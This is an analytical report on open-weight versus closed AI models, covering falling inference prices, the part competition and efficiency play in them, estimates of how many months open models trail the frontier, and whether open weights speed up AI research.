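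*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, because recent reasoning models write many more tokens per question. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price then available. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a practice version of AIME. The paper also estimated a 4.7-fold fall on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, but from only 13 data points, so the true figure could range from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. The cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

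These estimates all follow the best bargains. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market, using 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model based on many benchmarks. The calculation fits the equation

log p = α + βθ + δ

where p is a model's price per token, θ its capability, β the extra price of more capability, and δ a term that differs from month to month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it came to a fall of about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Bargains fell somewhat faster at the top of the range. The lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 37% a year, and the lowest among those above the 75th percentile by 57%.

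Zhu's figure depends heavily on which benchmarks define capability. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models appear to have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of models, but it reduces the estimated fall to 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero.

How the price of a completed task has changed is less clear. Zhu's first version reported a result per completed task, but Zhu later withdrew it. The result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The corrected estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lowest price of completing tasks to a given standard was falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute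 it.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch (2025) | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Epoch (2026) | Cheapest way to complete tasks | since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5.3 and 11.7 times |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7 times |

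The larger figures may also overstate the fall in prices for real work, because benchmarks may overrate small models. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall.

### Chips and efficiency

Better hardware explains a small part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computation drops by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The Epoch estimate they cite is that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Both factors are much smaller than a fivefold decline.

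More efficient models and software, including distillation, mixtures of experts and better batching, account for a larger part of the fall in prices. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. The gain could have come from better software, from other improvements in the chips, such as faster memory, or from both.

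Closed developers invented several of the main techniques, so efficiency gains would have lowered prices even without open weights, though perhaps more slowly.

### Separating competition from efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the fall in AI prices came from competition. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so a host that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to cheaper ones. If open models sell close to cost, the fall in their prices reflects technical progress. A closed developer can charge a larger margin but may have to reduce it as rivals appear. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, shrinking margins could explain the difference.

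They fitted the same equation to all models and then to open models alone:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

Here t is time, and the logit function stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. Their main results use only models that beat earlier ones on score or on price. In that sample, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 5.3 times a year for all models and 4.6 times for open ones. On AIME the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. Dividing the open-model trend by 1.43 for hardware leaves the efficiency gain, and dividing the overall trend by the open-model trend leaves competition:

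GPQA: 5.3 = 1.43 × 3.2 × 1.15

AIME: 11.7 = 1.43 × 3.3 × 2.5

The table shows these factors as shares of the total fall, calculated using logarithms so that the shares add up to 100%. The bottom two rows repeat the calculation for all the models in the data, including those that were poor value when they were released.

| Sample | Hardware | Efficiency | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, best-value models | 21% | 70% | 9% |
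| AIME, best-value models | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| GPQA, all models | 27% | −12% | 85% |
| AIME, all models | 18% | 32% | 50% |

The third row implies that models became less efficient, which is hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the best-value sample because developers build many of the other models for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Even in that sample the results are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPQA is 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones. These ranges overlap so much that the data are compatible with competition having had no effect. The intervals for AIME also overlap.

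The method also assumes that hosts sold open models close to cost throughout. If hosts' margins shrank between 2024 and 2025, the method overstates the effect of efficiency and understates that of competition. It makes the opposite error if closed developers became more efficient faster than open ones. For models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA, the lowest overall price dropped suddenly without a matching drop among open models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition, but a closed developer finding a cheaper way to build a model of that quality would have produced the same pattern.

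The competition they estimate also need not involve open weights. Google and OpenAI would compete for customers even if every model were closed.

The comparison also misses any one-off discount. Suppose a closed model costs $10 and a new open model of the same quality costs $2, so buyers who switch save 80% at once. If both prices then halve every year, the two trends are identical and the method shows no effect of competition, even though the open model is still 80% cheaper.

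### How much cheaper are open models?

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured this discount using daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter for May to September 2025. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less. The open models' GPQA scores were about 90% of the closed models' scores.

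Nagle and Yue attribute the discount mainly to competition among hosts. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five providers sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably set by Anthropic. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation.

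Open models may also be cheap for reasons unrelated to their licences, since many come from China. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used to produce tokens, found that in April 2026 American companies' list prices for the output of their leading reasoning models were roughly 3 to 30 times as high as those of Chinese companies. Its possible explanations include more efficient infrastructure, differences in quality and speed, subsidies and exchange rates. A Chinese company with closed models could have most of the same advantages.

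Open-weight models also seem to be cheaper when cost is measured by results instead of tokens, at least on one kind of task. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems. Open and closed models were equally accurate, and the open ones cost substantially less per correct answer.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and accounted for 96% of the revenue, even though open models were much cheaper. Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could have saved by switching to open models.

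1. For each week in the summer of 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open alternative with a higher benchmark score and a lower price.
2. They moved all of each such model's tokens to the open alternative. Where several open models qualified, they tried choosing the cheapest, the best-performing and the best value.
3. Buyers would have saved between 57% and 80% of total spending on the platform, with a median of 70.6%.
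4. Applying the median to an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

The calculation assumes that one model can fully replace another if it scores higher on a single benchmark. Anthropic earned $2.7 million of the $4.2 million that went to the leading closed developers through OpenRouter in one week of September 2025. Programmers who chose Claude for long coding sessions may have had good reasons that tests of science questions and programming puzzles don't measure. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and present their estimate as the implied value of everything missing from their data, including reliability, legal accountability and the trouble of rewriting prompts. In most of their regressions, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they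 allowed the influence of scores to differ between open and closed models.

Nagle and Yue also assume that the open model would use as many tokens as the closed one. In Fountoulakis and colleagues' comparison, a 19-fold saving per token was only a sixfold saving on the whole job.

Prices would also have changed. Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens, so if most of the rest had moved to them, hosts would have had to serve several times as many and might have run short of chips. Closed developers would probably have cut prices to keep their customers, who would then have saved money without switching.

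The market estimate is also uncertain, and Nagle and Yue describe their market figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. They start from $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025 and assume exponential growth, which puts the second half at $26.5 billion, about three times as much. If spending had stayed level, the market for the year would have been $17.2 billion and the savings $12.1 billion.

The $24.8 billion is money that buyers did not save, so it can't explain a fall in what they paid. Nagle and Yue also made a more useful estimate, of how much more the users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The increase equals 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter, or $0.35 to $1.23 billion across the market. It is small mainly because open models took only about 4% of revenue, but also because many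 of them had closed substitutes, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, that cost less than the most popular closed models. The users of open models would themselves have paid roughly 25% to 85% more. The estimate probably understates the benefit of open weights, since it assumes that closed developers would have charged the same without open competitors.

### OpenRouter in 2026

Use of open models on OpenRouter appears to have grown a great deal since Nagle and Yue's study. In the summer of 2025, open models accounted for 15% to 30% of tokens each week. By early December 2026, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, accounted for 73%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, but a change this large almost certainly means the open share has risen.

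The shift in spending is smaller than the shift in tokens. In 2025 open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones on average, by the measure Nagle and Yue used for market shares. If that ratio still held, and all the Chinese models were open and all the others closed, the Chinese models' 73% of tokens would bring in about 30% of the revenue.

OpenRouter's customers gained more from falling prices than an average of list prices suggests. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu found that the price of a given level of capability fell 86% in a year with all models weighted equally and 95% with more weight on heavily used models.

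But Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 0.3% to 1% of the market. It attracts developers who want to switch between models easily, and they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap new one. Its figures exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, large companies' direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter also measures usage in tokens, so a few automated programs that process a lot of text can outweigh thousands of people asking questions.

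### Prices before and after open releases

If open releases force closed developers to charge less, closed prices should fall soon afterwards. This effect is hard to observe because closed developers rarely change the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data, and according to Zhu, the prices of models already on sale fell by just 7% a year. Instead of cutting those prices, developers release better models at similar or lower prices, and they plan those releases months ahead.

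The best evidence that companies cut prices in direct response to an open-weight release comes from China. DeepSeek released the weights of its V2 model on 6 May 2024 and charged 2 yuan (about $0.28) per million output tokens. On 15 May ByteDance began selling its closed Doubao model for 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its closed Qwen-Long by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. Such large price cuts on existing models, so soon after the release, look like a reaction to it. The three companies were also reacting to one another, as all of them were trying to win customers for their cloud businesses.

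*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices since 2020, also finds a break in the trend in May 2024. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* suggests that cheap open models pushed down the prices of the closed models that followed. Meta had released Llama 3 that April, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and Google announced the inexpensive Gemini 1.5 Flash a day later. But these launches came only the week after DeepSeek's release, so OpenAI and Google can't have developed the models in response to it, although they could have adjusted the prices.

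The evidence from DeepSeek's R1 is similar. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40, 63% less than its predecessor, o1-mini. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1's release. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and attributed the cut to more efficient serving. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, was also putting pressure on o3's price.

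In Zhu's index, three months account for most of the fall in prices between January 2025 and July 2026, and in each the fall came from new models. R1 accounts for 34% of the fall in February 2025 and o3-mini for 13%. GPT-4.1 nano and mini account for almost all of the fall in May, and GPT-5 nano and mini for 64% in September. Multiplying these figures by each month's share of the total gives about 7% for R1 and 35% for the five small OpenAI models. These shares are approximate because Zhu calculated each by removing one model at a time. The largest drops came when a closed developer released cheap models, though OpenAI may have priced them with open competitors in mind.

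DeepSeek's prices have risen as well as fallen. In February 2025 it ended an introductory discount on V3, which raised the price of output from $0.28 to $1.10 per million tokens. In September it cut the output price, by then $1.68, to $0.42 when it released V3.2-Exp, whose new attention mechanism needs less computation for long texts. That cut reflected lower costs, and a closed developer with the same design could have made it too.

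Kimi K3 had no visible immediate effect on existing prices. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and Zhu collected prices from the website Artificial Analysis on 9 August. Among 203 models with prices for both July and August, the median change was zero, and 72% kept the same lowest price. Two weeks is too short to see how K3 affected the pricing of new models. But from January to July 2026, while Chinese laboratories kept releasing weights, Zhu's index didn't fall.

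DeepSeek then raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, Mozilla reported. According to *Position*, DeepSeek's April price for its Pro model included a temporary discount, so part of the rise may have been the end of that discount. If DeepSeek had been selling below cost, some of the earlier fall in prices was a temporary subsidy. Open weights give customers some protection because they can move to another host that runs the same model, but this doesn't help if every host's costs go up.

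Closed developers' revenue grew throughout these events. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, in the months after R1 appeared. OpenAI's rose from $10 billion in May 2025 to $12 billion in July, according to the figures Nagle and Yue used. This growth doesn't rule out an effect on prices, since a growing market can bring in more revenue even as margins shrink. But free alternatives had not forced Anthropic to lower the list price of its main model. It charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

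### How much can be attributed to open weights?

In Gundlach and colleagues' best-value samples, competition accounts for 9% to 37% of the yearly fall in prices. Some of that must come from rivalry among closed developers, so open weights have probably contributed less than a third of the fall through pressure on margins. The statistical uncertainty is large, and the true effect could be almost zero or considerably larger. The price war in China suggests that the effect is real, at least in some markets.

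Open releases may also have made models more efficient. Other companies can study a published model, distil it, or write software that runs it faster, and developers of closed models can copy what works. Gundlach and colleagues' method would count all of this as technical progress. None of these studies measures how much of that progress would have happened without open releases.

The direct saving from choosing an open model is easier to estimate. By Nagle and Yue's figures, it was at most 3.5% of all spending in 2025, largely because buyers used open models much less than closed ones. The saving is presumably larger now, at least for OpenRouter's customers, who use open models far more than they did then.

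## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed ones by two to eight months, depending on the tests used. Models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card were further behind the closed models, probably by eight months to a year.

### From a score to a number of days

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that reached an open model's score. If the open weights came out on day R and the closed model on day T, the open model was R − T days behind at release.

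*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag for major open releases since May 2024, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. By 3 December, no open model had beaten K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag is the age of the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched, so it doesn't predict when an open model will reach 368.

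Among other leading open releases, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) trailed the best closed models by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) by 130 days, Kimi K3 (July 2026) by 95 days and Amazon's Ergo (December 2026) by 175 days. Ergo, the best American open model, was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Estimates that average a model's lag over every day tend to be larger than those that count only release days, because the lag is smallest on the day of release. K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after the date by which Moonshot had promised K3's weights. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in the meantime, K3's lag would have risen from 95 days to 195, for an average of 145.

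### The main estimates

Epoch AI averages the lag over days, using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. Epoch AI (2026) repeated the calculation for January to late May 2026 and got four months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Six months also fits better with the average score difference of 8 points. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,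 which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The longest of the main estimates comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

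p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

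CAISI set out to compare Chinese models with American ones, but its results also bear on open models because the leading Chinese model, V4 Pro, was open-weight. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look weak.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking ability, partly because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on several simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps without help.

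| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, daily average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, daily average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Several leading models at release | roughly 2 to 6 months |

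### One model with five different lags

The estimated lag depends at least as much on the test as on the model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general and hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the first-match method to another Artificial Analysis index. The table gives the closed model that each group found comparable to GLM-5.2 and the lag between the two release dates.

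| Evaluator | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
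| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag vary similarly. By CAISI's reading, the model matched closed models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. In the text of its technical paper, DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own estimate was eight months.

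### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or by training on material that resembles them. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suspects that the developers of open models pursue public scores more aggressively. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

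CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 only partly fit this explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. But GLM-5.2 also trailed on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, where it scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Both models are close to the maximum on GPQA, so it can't separate them well. Some of the larger gap on PortBench may therefore come from the test's difficulty rather than its secrecy.

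Faulty testing could also make open models look worse than they are. The LessWrong analysis points out that people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts, which may serve a degraded copy of the model. This can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on servers it rented and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. Even so, Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

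Unreleased closed models, by contrast, make the lag look shorter than it is, because Raschka and Epoch can only count models that outsiders have been able to test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, scored 80.1% on PortBench when CAISI tested it. That was nearly 20 points above Opus 4.8 and almost twice GLM-5.2's score.

CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The public versions may refuse to help with hacking, so open-weight models are probably less far behind what an ordinary customer can use than behind what the closed models are capable of.

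The size of the gap can depend heavily on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The first to match it was the 405B version of Llama, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the closed frontier.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of task

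Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, was close to the best closed models on some tasks and far behind on others. On Raschka's index, counting back 95 days from 27 July leads to the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Mozilla collected more detailed results, most of which come from the companies themselves:

- K3 went straight to the top of a leaderboard where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it.
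- On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8.
- On FrontierSWE, a set of real software-engineering tasks, K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6.
- On a test of professional office work, K3 was 92 Elo points below Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

The gap was much wider in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The assessment also included a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20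 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

This makes the narrower hacking gap that AISI reported in July look less secure. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would repeat those jumps. By October, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it isn't clear that the gap widened again. Epoch found a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

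Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on data on how long a task models can complete. The research group METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 manages tasks of about 12 hours, which would put an open model of the same date at about 7 hours. For open models, Mozilla estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and the other estimates don't suggest that the gap is about to close.

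### What fits on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier. It counted models with up to 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was the best card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. These limits assume 4-bit weights and only 8,000 tokens of text. Epoch drew one trend line through the small models' best scores and another through the frontier models', then measured the average time between the lines.

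| Benchmark | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' votes) | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

Epoch summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months but warned that it may be longer in real use, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The long lag on LMArena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, supports this warning. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LMArena, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the lag there was shrinking.

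The 40-billion limit is high for reasoning models, some of which write 20,000 tokens per answer, according to Epoch. At that length, the key-value cache would leave room for only about 25 billion weights on an RTX 5090, unless the software compresses the cache.

Epoch's data stop in August 2025, but there are several comparisons from 2026:

- Google released Gemma 4 31B in April. Artificial Analysis gave it 39 points, comparable to GPT-5 at its low setting, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. GPT-5 was then eight months old, and an earlier closed model may have scored 39 before it.
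- Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 in the same comparison, level with GPT-5 at its medium setting.
- Its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 in May, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Probably no closed model had scored that high before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the lag was at most about nine months.
- Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on Epoch's ECI when it came out in February. OpenAI's o3, with 147.3, had passed that score more than ten months earlier.

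These results fall within Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months, mostly in the upper half. There is no sign that small models have fallen much further behind, but all four comparisons use general benchmarks rather than private tests of long tasks.

### The best open models no longer run at home

In May 2024, Llama 3 70B was the best open model for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, according to Hugging Face. It was also one of the strongest open models of any size. An expensive laptop can no longer run a model that close to the best open ones. K3 needs at least a dozen data-centre cards. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to its entry in Raschka's gallery of models, and would need the memory of 18 RTX 5090s even at 4 bits per weight. CAISI rented data-centre GPUs to test both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

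Mozilla's September figures show that the gap depends heavily on hardware. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one. The best open model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. The gap could be wider for home users, because gaming cards can only hold much smaller models than data-centre GPUs can.

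The lags of two to eight months therefore apply to organisations that can buy or rent servers, and to anyone who pays a host to run the model. People who want to run a model on a single gaming graphics card need a smaller one, which usually matches closed models from most of a year ago.

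## Does cheaper access to weights speed up AI research?

Released weights let outsiders do research that closed services can't support, and they have probably sped up work on compressing, adapting and understanding models. It is much harder to show that they have sped up AI research as a whole, because the argument for that has several steps and most of the evidence concerns the early ones.

### The argument and where it could fail

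1. Lower costs bring in more experimenters. This fails if money was not what kept people out, or if closed services were already cheap enough for what they wanted to do.
2. The newcomers run more experiments, and different ones. This fails if they all try the same few ideas on the same few models.
3. Some of their findings are new. This fails if they mostly rediscover what companies already know and have not published.
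4. Findings on small models carry over to large ones. This fails if a technique that helps a 7B model does nothing for one with a trillion weights.
5. Other developers adopt the findings. This fails if nobody notices the useful ones, or if switching to them costs more than it saves.

The number of useful findings is the number of experiments multiplied by the share that succeed at each later step. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments a year, 20% of them produce something new, a tenth of the new findings hold for large models, and developers adopt half of those. That makes ten useful findings a year. If a release leads to ten times as many experiments and the percentages stay the same, there will be 100. If the newcomers mostly repeat one another, so that only 4% of the larger number of experiments produce something new, there will be 20.

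Cheaper access increases use, though perhaps not dramatically. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, meaning a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would multiply use by about 2.1. The estimate is preliminary and concerns paying customers, so a student with no budget may respond more strongly to a free download.

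### What more people add when computation is scarce

Economists often model the rate of discovery as depending on the number of researchers and the stock of existing knowledge. AI research also needs computation for its experiments. A simple formula with all three is

new ideas per year = K ÷ (a/C + (1 − a)/L)

where K represents the contribution of existing knowledge, C is the amount of computation and L the number of researchers, both relative to today's level, and a, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the research depends on computation. With K = 1, the formula gives these results:

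| Researchers | Computation | New ideas if a = 0.5 | New ideas if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding researchers without adding computation can't raise the output of ideas above 1/a times its starting level. When a is 0.9, a hundred times as many researchers produce only 11% more ideas.

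Duplicated work reduces the gain further. The economist Charles Jones accounted for this in a 1995 growth model by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, ten times as many researchers count as only 3.2 times as many, and the gain with a = 0.5 falls from 82% to 52%.

The formula assumes that extra people can't easily make up for missing computation, which is disputed. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that researchers and computation could readily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for how large frontier experiments have become.

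Dependence on computation also varies between kinds of research, and it is very high for pretraining. Suppose a thousand hobbyists each have a gaming card that works a fifth as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, and run it eight hours a day. Repeating V3's pretraining would take them about four and a half years, even if they could link the cards perfectly. But they could each repeat the best run from the Tina project, which improved a small reasoning model for $9, at a total cost of $9,000. (A thousand copies of one experiment would still yield only one finding, of course.)

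A release therefore adds people and also lowers *a* for research that starts from a finished model, because each experiment needs far less computation. For research on pretraining, downloading a model saves little computation, so the shortage remains. If the formula is roughly right, open weights should speed up fine-tuning, compression and the study of trained models much more than the search for better ways to pretrain.

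### Research that needs the weights

Some research requires access to a model's weights, including work on quantization, most new fine-tuning methods, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which kinds of conclusion researchers can reliably draw from each kind of model.

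| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do a task at all | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

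One problem with closed models is that their owners change and withdraw them. A 2023 study found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that the test contained only primes, so the models might have changed only which answer they tended to guess. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

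A closed service also contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's text, search the web or filter the answers, and an outsider can't tell which part of the system produced a result. If one closed product beats another at arithmetic, for example, a researcher can't tell whether its model is better or whether it uses a calculator.

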